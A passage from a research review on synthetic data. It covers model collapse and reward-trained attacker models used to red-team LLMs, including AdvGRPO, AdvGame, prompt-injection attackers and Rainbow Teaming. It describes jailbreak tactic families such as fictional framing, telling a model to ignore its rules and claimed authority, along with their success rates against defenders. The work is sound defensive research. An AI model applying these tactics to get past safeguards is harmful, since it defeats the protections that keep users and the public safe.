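because both answers vary around the profile's average. If the random forest is close to the best possible predictor, that comes to about 0.49. By accuracy, the perfect sample would therefore rank below Claude, Gemini and GPT. It would even rank below giving everyone the average answer, which has an error of about 0.34.

A generated sample can also have roughly the right spread even when the variation comes from a different source than it does in real people. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues ran three of the models again at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0, and the spread hardly changed. GPT's standard deviation on general attitudes was 0.49 at the lower temperature and 0.51 at the higher one. The model also gave nearly the same answers to the same profile, with a correlation of 0.90 between its scores at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0. So roughly nine tenths of the variation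 in GPT's answers came from differences between profiles. Among real people, profiles explained only about a quarter of the variation in the random forest analysis.

Exaggerated differences between groups apparently offset this in GPT's answers. The average scores of its education groups were 1.8 times as spread out as the real ones, and Grok's were 3.4 times. A red-team dataset built from personas could likewise score well on spread because the personas differ, even if each persona's attacks were much the same.

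### Replies on Reddit

Free text leaves more room for variety than a four-point scale. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe a month spent trying to use generated replies in HumanLM, a Stanford-led project that trains models to imitate users. In one test, a model replied to a Reddit post asking whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives. It gave a balanced answer when the prompt was simple. A more careful prompt got it to take a side, but its replies gave much the same reasons. Real users also mocked the poster or explained why Reddit was becoming more political.

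Wu and Khatua then used mean log-probability to measure how predictable the replies were to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. This is the average logarithm of the probability Qwen gave each token in a text, and it is closer to zero for more predictable text. With natural logarithms, a mean of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of 37%, and a mean of −3 to 5%.

Replies written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell in the same narrow, high-probability range as Qwen's own. The human replies were less probable overall and covered a range that Wu and Khatua call "much wider", though they give no ratio. They attribute the overlap between the models to language models converging on a shared statistical picture of the world. A simpler possibility is that both companies trained their models on similar text and then trained them to be helpful assistants. Either way, adding a second company's model to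 a generator may add less variety than one would expect.

Generated replies can also make a training method look better than it is. Wu and Khatua trained one model on 10,000 generated replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, rewarding each model when its reply resembled the one in the data. The reward rose steadily on the generated replies but barely moved on the real ones, so a developer who had only the generated replies would have concluded that the method worked.

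### Improbable wording and missing behaviour

A text's low probability under a model is weak evidence that generated data lacks texts of that kind. A misspelling or an unusual name makes a text less probable without adding a new idea, while an entirely new attack tactic written in plain English could be as probable as a routine request. A kind of reply can also be common even though every example of it is improbable, as when many people mock a post in different words. The Qwen scores show that real people write things Qwen would seldom write, but finding out whether whole kinds of behaviour are missing requires sorting the texts by kind.

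*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 simulated users with real ones. The researchers took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public log of real chats, and gave each simulated user the same goals as the real users. A language model described how each user behaved, for example how they made requests or responded to mistakes, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. The researchers then measured the distance between the real and simulated distributions, which is zero if they are identical.

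Two sets of real users were 0.028 apart on coding and 0.020 apart on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest general-purpose model, was 0.246 away from real users on coding and 0.466 away on writing. On coding, it missed real behaviour and added behaviour that real users seldom show in about equal measure, so its distribution was shifted as well as narrow. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users because the texts shared topics and vocabulary.

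Training on real people's replies did not solve the problem. As with the survey, imitating individuals well did not produce the right mix of people. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to work out the beliefs and emotions behind a reply before writing it, and rewards agreement with what the real person wrote. In a study with 111 participants, 56% rated the model's reply as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, against 45% for the best alternative. Yet in the test by Mehri and colleagues, a HumanLM model trained on Reddit opinions only matched Gemini on coding, at 0.247, and did worse on writing, at 0.531.

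Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, measure coverage directly as the share of real behaviour clusters that contain at least one simulated user. On the same coding conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covered 63% of clusters with an ordinary prompt. Giving it a persona from a public collection lowered this to 58.5%, and personas also lowered coverage for three of the other four models. The researchers then had a model compare 600 other real conversations and list how the users differed. They drew combinations of these features at the frequencies found in the real data and told GPT-5.5 to simulate users with those features. This raised its coverage to 78%, and the same method raised the older GPT-4o's coverage from 30% to 73%.

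So the models could produce much of the missing behaviour on request but seldom did so unprompted. Showing them real examples may not be enough to change this. In a simpler test with weather reports, coverage was 21% with a plain prompt and 24% with the whole set of source reports pasted in, but 68% when the researchers sampled the features explicitly. That method still needs real data, and a behaviour that never appears in the data will not be on the list of features to sample.

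### Model collapse

Rare material can also disappear when models train on other models' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). A model loses the tails of the original distribution early in the collapse, and by the late stage its output bears little resemblance to the original and often has very little variety.

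A model can lose a rare kind of text even if it learns the proportions perfectly. Suppose one in 1,000 real texts is of a rare kind. If the model writes 1,000 new texts, the chance that none is of that kind is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a second model trained only on the new texts will give the rare kind a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can recover it. Sometimes the new set will contain two or three rare texts instead, so the average share over many repetitions stays at 0.1%, but a later round can still lose them. Rare kinds disappear first because a kind that makes up 10% of the texts has almost no chance of vanishing in one round, though after enough rounds only one kind is left.

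Real models also add errors, because they can't represent every distribution and their training is imperfect. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability. They also produced some text to which it assigned very low probability, but this was mostly error, such as a passage on church architecture that turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. This is another reason not to treat improbable text as coverage. The experiment probably overstates the loss from ordinary sampling, because the models generated text by searching for likely continuations.

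In the same experiment, performance fell only slightly when each round included a random 10% of the original data. For *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the earlier data. Their analysis of linear regression explains the difference. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total after n rounds is n times the first round's error. With accumulation, round i adds only about 1/i² of that amount, so the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first round's error.

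That limit applies to average error, which can stay low while rare material disappears. In their experiment with pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data still produced both men and women but apparently stopped producing glasses and accessories. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, which explains some of the disagreement. They expect no catastrophic rise in average error for models trained on the growing mixture of real and generated text online, but they expect some real tail data to be lost and can't say how much. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a different claim, *strong* model collapse, in which even 0.1% of generated data can stop a model from improving further. This could happen without the model's error ever growing out of control.

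Counting the examples in a rare category may not reveal the loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image generators for six rounds on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing, with random noise added to some of the generated ones. After the last round, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had blurred the pictures of bags and made the classifier label other items as bags. Similarly, the number of generated attacks labelled "pathogen" could stay the same while the convincing ones disappeared.

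Most attack generation resembles a single round of this process, because a generator that learned largely from human text writes a batch of attacks and a defence trains on them. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model trained only on generated data need not collapse if the model supplying that data draws on stable sources. A single round can still do damage. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced real data on the shapes of molecules with generated data, most of the harm came in the first round. If a batch lacks a rare attack only by chance, the generator can still write it, so the developer can generate more. Collapse itself becomes a risk when developers use one batch of generated attacks as the seeds or training data for the next and stop including real ones.

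### From respondents to attackers

The comparisons with surveys and chat logs give some reason to expect that generated attacks will cluster around a model's usual choices, even with personas or a second generator. They give less reason to expect that generated attacks will be less varied than real ones in every case, since some generated samples varied widely but covered the wrong range. The size of the gap in these studies can't be used to estimate the gap for attacks, because it varied between models and between questions in a single survey, and none of the studies asked a model to write something it had been trained to refuse.

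Tests with simulated people can also be too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated people volunteered all the relevant information at the start and never became truly frustrated. A simulated attacker who states a harmful aim early or gives up after one refusal would likewise make a defence look stronger than it is.

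The biggest difference is that attackers adapt. Someone whose request is refused can reword it, try another tactic or copy one that worked for somebody else. Eurobarometer respondents have no such reason to change their answers, so a sample that matched last month's answers would probably still be useful this month. But suppose a guard model blocks 990 familiar attacks in a month and misses ten of a rare kind. If one in ten of the blocked attackers switches to the method that works, the rare kind grows from 1% of attacks to about 11%. Even a perfect copy of the first month's attacks would then poorly represent the second month's, especially the attacks that the guard misses.

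## Attack generators trained by reward

An attacker trained by reward can adapt as a defence changes, which a fixed dataset can't do. Several experiments have tested whether the reward also makes its attacks less varied.

### An early attacker that repeated itself

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, introduced the idea of training one language model to attack another. Both the attacker and the target chatbot were built on Gopher, a large DeepMind model. They first generated attacks without a reward, by asking the attacker for a list of questions to put to someone and giving it no examples (zero-shot generation). This produced half a million different questions. A classifier labelled 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive, 18,444 in all.

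Next they trained the attacker with a reward that rose with the classifier's estimate of how likely a reply was to be offensive. To keep the attacker from repeating one question, they added a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the attacker's next-word probabilities move away from the starting model's. With the weakest penalty they tried, over 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. The attacker had found a playful hypothetical question that worked and kept generating versions of it.

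With a somewhat stronger penalty, the attacker's questions were about as difficult and as diverse as those that paid people had written for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) dataset. Difficulty means how often a question drew an offensive reply, and diversity means how few short runs of words the questions shared. So in 2022 a reward-trained attacker could vary its wording about as much as paid people did, but this measure doesn't show whether the two sets of questions covered the same kinds of attack.

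About 36% of the human questions in BAD were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the reward-trained attacker's. Perez and colleagues also listed the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that were most likely to be part of an offensive reply, and 37 of them appeared nowhere in BAD. They concluded that human and automatic red-teaming find different failures and complement each other. Part of the difference may come from quantity, since the model asked half a million questions and BAD has only 2,598 that open a conversation. A count of the failures that only humans found would be more direct evidence of what generated attacks miss. The classifier may also have limited the model's search, because it learned what counts as offensive from BAD.

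### Training an attacker and a defender together

In the 2022 experiment the chatbot never changed. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe a Microsoft method called AdvGRPO, in which the attacker and the defender take turns to train, much as in OpenAI's GPT-Red. Both models come from Qwen2.5, a family of open models. The larger of the two attackers has 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and the defender has 7 billion. In its simplest version, with one message per attack, the attacker's training goes as follows:

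1. The program picks a harmful goal from AdvBench, a public list of such goals, and the attacker writes eight prompts for it.
2. The defender answers each prompt.
3. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scores each answer from 0 to 1. An answer scores high if it fits the goal and is harmful or detailed. The judge also scores each prompt on whether it is coherent and still pursues the goal.
4. The program compares each attack's score with those of the other attacks on the same goal.
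5. Training raises the probability of the attacks that did better than their group and lowers the probability of the others.

After ten of these steps, the attacker stops changing and the defender trains. Half of the defender's prompts are attacks, and it gets more reward when its answer helps the attacker less. The other half are harmless requests, and it gets reward for answering them well, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

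The comparison in the fourth step is the group-relative reward that gives GRPO (group relative policy optimization) its name. If r is an attack's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group, the attack's advantage is

A = (r − μ) / σ.

Suppose two of the eight attacks score 1 and the other six score 0. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. The successes get 1.73 each whether they used the same tactic or different ones. If all eight attacks get the same score, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. AdvGRPO does this calculation separately for the answer scores and the prompt scores, then combines the results with more weight on the answers.

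The training produces strong attackers. The 14-billion-parameter model got GPT-4.1 to comply with 23% of held-out AdvBench goals in a single message before training and 79% after. Bullwinkel and colleagues start the joint training with an already trained attacker, because an untrained one's attacks are so easy to deflect that the defender learns little from them.

### Less protection against human-written jailbreaks

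Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the defenders on four public sets of attacks. HarmBench and WildGuardTest are general safety tests. WildJailbreak contains generated attacks that combine tactics found in real chats. The DAN set, named after the well-known "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, contains jailbreaks that people wrote. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Test set | Before training | After training against the 7B attacker | After training against the 14B attacker |
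|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 |
| DAN | 39.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 |

With the larger attacker, success rates fell by at least three quarters on the first three sets but by only 39% on DAN. Using the larger attacker instead of the smaller one made a clear difference on WildJailbreak but hardly any on DAN. These figures come from one training run per attacker. In three shorter runs, the success rate on DAN averaged 22.9% with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so the larger attacker's small improvement there could be due to chance, though the weak overall result on DAN probably isn't.

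Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the defender did poorly on DAN because the attacker had shown it too few kinds of attack. By the end of training, the attacker almost always presented its request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The researchers tried two ways of making its word choice less predictable. One changed the attacks little. The other, a bonus for unpredictability, raised the average distance between attacks on the same goal, the usual measure of spread, from 0.30 to 0.34 and cut the success rate from 84% to 73%. When they read the attacks, they found more kinds of cover story, such as documentaries and training courses, but every attack still wrapped the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting, so the bonus had added little real variety of tactics.

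### A defender that did better on DAN

Generated data alone can't explain AdvGRPO's 24.0%. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had already trained an attacker and a defender together at Meta, with a method called AdvGame. Their defender started from the same Qwen model and also trained on generated attacks, but only 10.3% of DAN attacks succeeded against it, according to the same results table in *Learning to Attack and Defend*.

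The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the teams used different judges. For the same untrained model, one team measured a success rate of 18.8% on HarmBench and the other measured 31.6%. Their measurements of that model on DAN were close, at 39.3% and 36.3%, so the judges probably don't account for most of the gap. AdvGame's defender still answered 94% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 89% for AdvGRPO's, so it didn't achieve its score by refusing everything.

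AdvGame differs from AdvGRPO in three ways that could matter. Its attacker rewrites plain harmful requests from WildJailbreak instead of working from AdvBench. Its judge compares two attacks and the replies they drew instead of giving scores, and training makes the better attack more likely. The attacks and replies used in training come from running averages of the two models, which makes training steadier.

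When Paulus and colleagues replaced the comparisons with GRPO, the success rate of DAN attacks rose from 10.3% to 31.7%, even though a model generated the training attacks in both cases. GRPO may have narrowed the range of training attacks, but they describe its training as unstable, which alone could have weakened the defender. In a more direct test of reward, they trained one attacker only to produce correctly formatted prompts, with no reward for breaking the defender. The resulting defender let through 15.0% of DAN attacks, compared with 10.3% when the attacker was rewarded for success. At least with this method, rewarding success therefore went with slightly better protection against human-written jailbreaks.

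But with Meta's Llama 3.1 as the defender, AdvGame only reduced the success rate on DAN from 49.3% to 42.0%, while the rates on the other three sets fell by 70% or more. With Qwen, it reduced DAN successes by 72%, compared with at least 85% on each of the others. So the success rate on DAN fell by the smallest proportion for AdvGRPO and for both versions of AdvGame. This is some evidence that defences trained on generated attacks carry over less well to human-written ones. But DAN is only one human-written test set, and its prompts may be harder to defend against for reasons unrelated to who wrote them.

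### A more successful attacker and a weaker defender

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the link between attacker and defence using prompt injections against AI agents. They used two existing reward-trained attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect successful attacks on two small models. They then trained each model on each collection by two methods, which gave four comparisons, and tested the trained models with three kinds of attack not used in training.

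PISmith was a more successful attacker than RL-Hammer. Against one of the models, Qwen3-4B, it succeeded at least once on 69% of the training tasks, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer, and it collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 4,282. But training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four comparisons. Where the gap was largest, the most effective of the three test attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time after training on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

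He and colleagues think PISmith was repeating a few tactics on more tasks. The test had only 40 tasks, so each one is worth 2.5 percentage points. The other three comparisons differ by only one or two tasks, which is too little to show much, but the one large difference is enough to show that the attacker with the higher success rate doesn't always supply the better training data.

Their other measurement comes closer to measuring coverage. They had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how well the tactics collected so far explained unseen attacks. If an attacker keeps discovering useful tactics, this score should keep rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on one model and 0.35 on the other. PISmith's stagnated or drifted down after the first two measurements. A version with an added reward for new tactics reached about 0.60 and 0.77, so there were more useful tactics to find.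 But the unseen attacks came from other researchers, so the score doesn't measure coverage of what real attackers do.

### Measuring the loss of variety

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce and measure the narrowing that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported. The attacker was again the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Only success earned a reward. Each of the three runs updated the attacker 24 times and the defender 12 times.

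Attack diversity retention, or ADR, compares the attacker's spread with its spread before training. After every update, the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals that it doesn't train on. A program called an encoder turns each attack into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For each goal b, d_b(u) is the average distance between pairs of attacks after update u, and

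ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

where the sums run over the goals. An ADR of 1 means that the attacker has kept its original spread, and 0.75 means that it has lost a quarter of it. Because ADR only compares attacks that share a goal, a wide choice of goals can't raise it. *CoFiBreak* (2026) identifies this mixing of goal and tactic as a flaw in embedding distances.

At the end of training, ADR was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. During training, the share of goals the attacker achieved on its first attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Tava scored these attempts against the original defender, so the rise comes only from changes in the attacker.

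The spread sometimes grew before it shrank. In one run, ADR jumped to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In another, it reached 1.66 after the second update. A developer who measured only at that point would have concluded that reward made the attacks more diverse. The reward may have first pushed the attacker out of its old patterns, before it settled into new ones.

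Some of the later fall in ADR comes from the attacks getting longer. They grew in all three runs, to about twice their original length in two, and the encoder tends to place longer attacks closer together. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the final ADR was between 0.68 and 0.72, so length seems to explain less than half of the loss.

Tava also sorted the successful attacks from training into seven families by matching each one to the most similar of seven short descriptions. The table pools the three runs.

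| Family of attack | First three updates (541 successes) | Last three updates (5,616 successes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction or hypothetical | 14.4% | 63.2% |
| Change of format, such as a summary or translation | 53.2% | 15.7% |
| Telling the model to ignore its rules | 16.8% | 7.7% |
| Innocent-looking backstory | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| Playing a character | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Disguised wording | 0.6% | 0.1% |
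| Claimed authority | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The rarest families lost most of their share, as one would expect if training suppresses rare kinds of attack. Character-playing attacks fell from 3.9% to 2.2% of successes, but their number rose from about 21 to about 124 because the attacker succeeded much more often. A developer who keeps every successful attack can still find these and give them more weight. Attacks that claimed authority fell from about four successes to at most two, which left almost none to reweight.

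The runs also ended with different mixes of attacks. Fiction and hypotheticals made up 79% of successes at the last update in one run and only 32% in another. Pooling attacks from several independently trained attackers might therefore recover some of the variety that each one loses, although Tava didn't test this. Narrowing can also happen within families. In one run, attacks within the same family grew more alike even as the seven families became more evenly represented.

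### Does a moving defender keep the attacker varied?

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that training the defender delayed the narrowing of the attacker's attacks but did not prevent it. A defender that learns might be expected to push the attacker to try new attacks, because its previous best ones stop working. The paper compared an attacker facing such a defender with one facing a defender that never changed. After 12 updates, the attacker's ADR was 0.891 with the learning defender and 0.496 with the unchanging one. By update 24, the difference had almost gone, at 0.552 and 0.519.

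The gap at update 12 probably overstates the delay. Tava ran each version only once, and the two attackers already differed by 0.16 after two updates, before the learning defender had learned anything. The three runs from the first study also had learning defenders, and their ADR at update 12 was between 0.70 and 0.76. The 0.496 is below that range, but the 0.891 is above it. But each defender update was only about 12 small steps, so a defender that learned faster might have had more effect.

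A third attacker learned at half the usual rate. It kept almost all of its variety up to update 12, when its ADR was 0.995, but its ADR had fallen to 0.705 by the end. At that point a little over half of its attacks worked, compared with 84% for the attacker that learned at full speed against a defender that was also training. So slower training preserved some variety, partly because the attacker hadn't improved as much.

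Tava then looked for what influenced all three attackers. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous round. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. This advantage was about the same whether or not the defender had just been updated, and it also appeared when the defender never changed. From the first update onwards, successful attacks were more alike than the attacker's output as a whole, so an attacker that learns from its successes learns from a narrower range of attacks than it wrote.

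### How a small advantage takes over

Ten percentage points may seem too little to make one tactic crowd out the others. The mathematics of reward training shows why it can be enough. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the untrained attacker writes attack x, π(x) the probability that the trained one does, and R(x) the average reward for that attack. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

E[R(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

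where E is the average over the trained attacker's output and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π, which mathematicians write π*, is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the quantity to be maximised, which then becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match.

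For two attacks a and b, dividing one probability by the other gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β).

If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, R is the chance of success. Tava used β = 0.005, so a 10-percentage-point advantage in success rate multiplies the odds of using a tactic by exp(0.1/0.005) = e²⁰, or about 485 million. If the untrained attacker uses a tactic once in 1,000 attacks, and that tactic works 10 points more often than everything else, then at the optimum the attacker would use anything else only about once in 485,000 attacks.

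The effect depends heavily on the penalty's strength. AdvGRPO set β to 0.1 for its attacker, so the same 10-point advantage multiplies the odds by only e, or about 2.7. An advantage of 50 points would multiply them by e⁵, or about 148. GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 when every score is 0 or 1. This at least doubles any advantage, so the formula with the plain reward understates the change in odds for both methods.

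Real training stops far short of this limit. In Tava's run with a learning defender, the most common four-word opening made up 7% to 16% of attacks in updates 7 to 11, and 83% to 88% in updates 21 to 24. If it was the same opening throughout, its odds grew between 25-fold and 100-fold, far less than 485 million-fold. The attacker had only 24 updates, and the training method removes the incentive to change any word's probability by more than about 20% in a single update.

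Even so, modest growth compounds. If a tactic's odds rise by 20% with each update, after 24 updates they have grown by a factor of 1.2²⁴, or about 80, which would take the tactic from 5% of attacks to 81%. A tactic that starts at 1%, and whose odds are divided by 1.2 with each update, would end at about 0.013%. The attacker in these experiments wrote 1,536 attacks per update, so that tactic would then appear on average once in every five updates. Because the attacker would so seldom try the tactic, training would have few chances to reward it if it started to work again, for example because the defender had changed.

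Unlike lowering the sampling temperature, which favours tactics that were already common, reward favours tactics that work, however rare they were at first. None of the untrained attackers' 20 successful attacks on the test goals used fiction or hypotheticals, yet these came to dominate the successes in training. Reward can therefore bring out an effective tactic that plain sampling would seldom produce. But it then gives the attacker no incentive to keep its second-best tactics, even if they work almost as well. By the last six updates of the run with a learning defender, the attacker had nearly abandoned its other methods, although attacks without its favourite opening still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for attacks with it.

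The obvious remedy is to reward novelty as well as success, but *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a diversity bonus sometimes made training collapse.

Tava does not claim to have proved that compounding causes the narrowing. The study didn't test whether changing the reward would stop it, and didn't measure how each update changed the probability of particular attacks. The 10-to-15-point advantage might reflect a weakness in this defender, a preference of the judge, or the attacker getting better at a tactic the more it uses it.

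### What ADR leaves out

Both of Tava's studies are small. The first has three runs and the second has one run for each version of the experiment. All the ADR figures come from the same kind of test, with 26 goals, one encoder to measure distance and one judge to decide which attacks succeeded. Nobody checked the judge's decisions by hand. If it tends to mark fictional stories as harmful, some of the move towards fiction could be the attacker learning to exploit that tendency. Tava also decided when to stop training after seeing that ADR had fallen, which makes the result look a little more certain than it is.

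For judging whether generated data misses real attacks, the baseline matters more than the sample size. ADR compares a trained attacker with the same model before training. The untrained model was a poor attacker: only 20 of its 624 test attacks (about 3%) worked across the three runs of the first study. Most of the variety that training removed was therefore among failed attempts. Failed attempts still matter for a guard model, but losing them is different from losing attacks that real people send.

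ADR also measures how varied the generated attacks are, not how well they cover real ones. It could fall to 0.6 while the attacker moved towards the tactics that real attackers use most. Neither of Tava's studies includes the in-the-wild attacks needed to check whether this happened.

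## Attack generators built for variety

An attacker trained only to succeed isn't rewarded for keeping its second-best tactics, so several teams have made variety part of the task. Attacks written by people aren't reliably varied either, since about 50 workers wrote most of the Anthropic collection. A program can assign an attack to every combination of harm and tactic, compare each new attack with thousands of earlier ones, and keep going after a person would be bored or upset. But automated attackers often either repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that don't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*.

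### One attack for every cell of a grid

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, use a technique called quality-diversity search. An ordinary search looks for the single best solution, while this one looks for the best solution of each kind. The kinds here are the cells of a grid, with ten categories of harm along one side (such as fraud or self-harm) and ten attack styles along the other (such as role play or misspelling). A language model writes the first prompts, and the program then repeats five steps:

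1. It picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new cell's harm and then to fit its style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the old one's.
4. The target model answers the new prompt.
5. A judge model compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that drew the more harmful answer stays.

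The last step protects variety because prompts are compared only with others in the same cell. Misspelling keeps its ten cells even if it works less well than role play. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts worked against two of Meta's Llama models, and 98% worked against two other open models. The search did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch, apparently because an attack that works for one crime often needs only small changes to work for another.

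Counting filled cells does not reveal repetition, because a full grid can still contain very similar prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues measured similarity with self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as prompts share more short runs of words. The grid scored 0.42 with the filter in the third step and 0.79 without it. Removing the filter also raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, because the search could reuse its most effective prompts in many cells.

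Rainbow Teaming also compares its method with an outside one, PAIR, which refines attacks on one harmful goal at a time. Rainbow Teaming scored 0.51 and PAIR 0.74 on the same 100 goals, with the same model writing the attacks. Neither comparison included human-written attacks, so these scores can't show whether the grid produces more varied attacks than a group of people would.

Someone also has to choose the grid's categories in advance, and Samvelyan and colleagues list these fixed categories as a limitation. The earlier pathogen conversation would not fit in the grid, because its danger is spread over many innocent-looking messages and each cell holds a single prompt. A developer who knew about that tactic could add it. The list of styles could also come from real attacks, as in WildTeaming, which collects tactics from users' chats.

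Each named cell covers many possible attacks, so one successful prompt doesn't exhaust it. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against a Llama 2 model, trained the model to refuse 1,200 of the resulting prompts, and kept another 300 for testing. Training reduced the success rate on the test prompts from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the trained model, it filled the same grid with new prompts, and 39% of them worked. The test prompts came from the original search, as the training prompts did, so they were a poor guide to what a new search would find.

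### Varied goals and a reward for being different

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to train variety into the attacker instead of supplying it from outside with a grid. Their method has two stages, the first of which collects varied goals. For prompt injections, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the goals after seeing a few examples. For jailbreaks, a model turned human red-teamers' prompts from another Anthropic dataset into goals, each with its own test of whether a reply achieves it, so the range of harms in that experiment came from people.

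The second stage trains the attacker, which makes five attempts at each goal and can see its earlier ones. The reward for an attempt is a product:

R = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity.

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt and keeps it close to an example attack for that goal. The difference term applies to the later attempts. Because the terms multiply, success alone can't make up for repetition. With the other terms equal, an attempt that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference gets 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.30. Beutel and colleagues added the brevity term to stop the attacker from making its attacks look more varied by padding them with arbitrary text.

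The difference term is meant to reward new tactics, not new subjects. An embedding φ(p) mixes the two, so the program finds the directions in which the goals differ and removes them:

φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P,

where P projects an embedding onto those directions. The difference score for attempt T is then

1 − max sim(φ_style(p_t), φ_style(p_T)),

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, and the maximum runs over all earlier attempts t. An attempt scores badly if it closely resembles even one of them.

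The table shows the jailbreak results against GPT-4 Turbo. Both diversity columns give average distances between attacks, so higher numbers mean more variety.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Earlier novelty reward ("curiosity") | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
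| Varied goals, no difference reward | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Varied goals, rewarded for overall difference | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Varied goals, rewarded for difference in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The attacker rewarded for style kept about 70% of the untrained model's style diversity while its success rate rose from 1% to 79%. This is good evidence that training for success doesn't have to destroy variety. However, all the attackers in the table are models. Human-written prompts supplied the goals but were not scored for diversity alongside the generated attacks.

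The attacks also had little to do with the goals the attackers were given. The success rates in the table come from OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags any harmful reply. The two attackers rewarded for difference succeeded only 3% of the time on the tests written for each goal. They had mostly learned to get something harmful out of the model, whatever the goal was, and so lost much of the range that human red-teamers had supplied. In the prompt injection experiment, only the goal-specific tests counted towards success. The style-rewarded attacker succeeded 35% of the time in that experiment, and its style diversity was 0.62, compared with 0.78 for the untrained model.

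Diversity scores can overstate how varied attacks are. Beutel and colleagues say that the curiosity attacker looks quite varied by their measures, but that its attacks are "fairly uniform to the human eye". An encoder responds to many features of a text, and an attacker rewarded for distance can change whichever features are easiest to alter.

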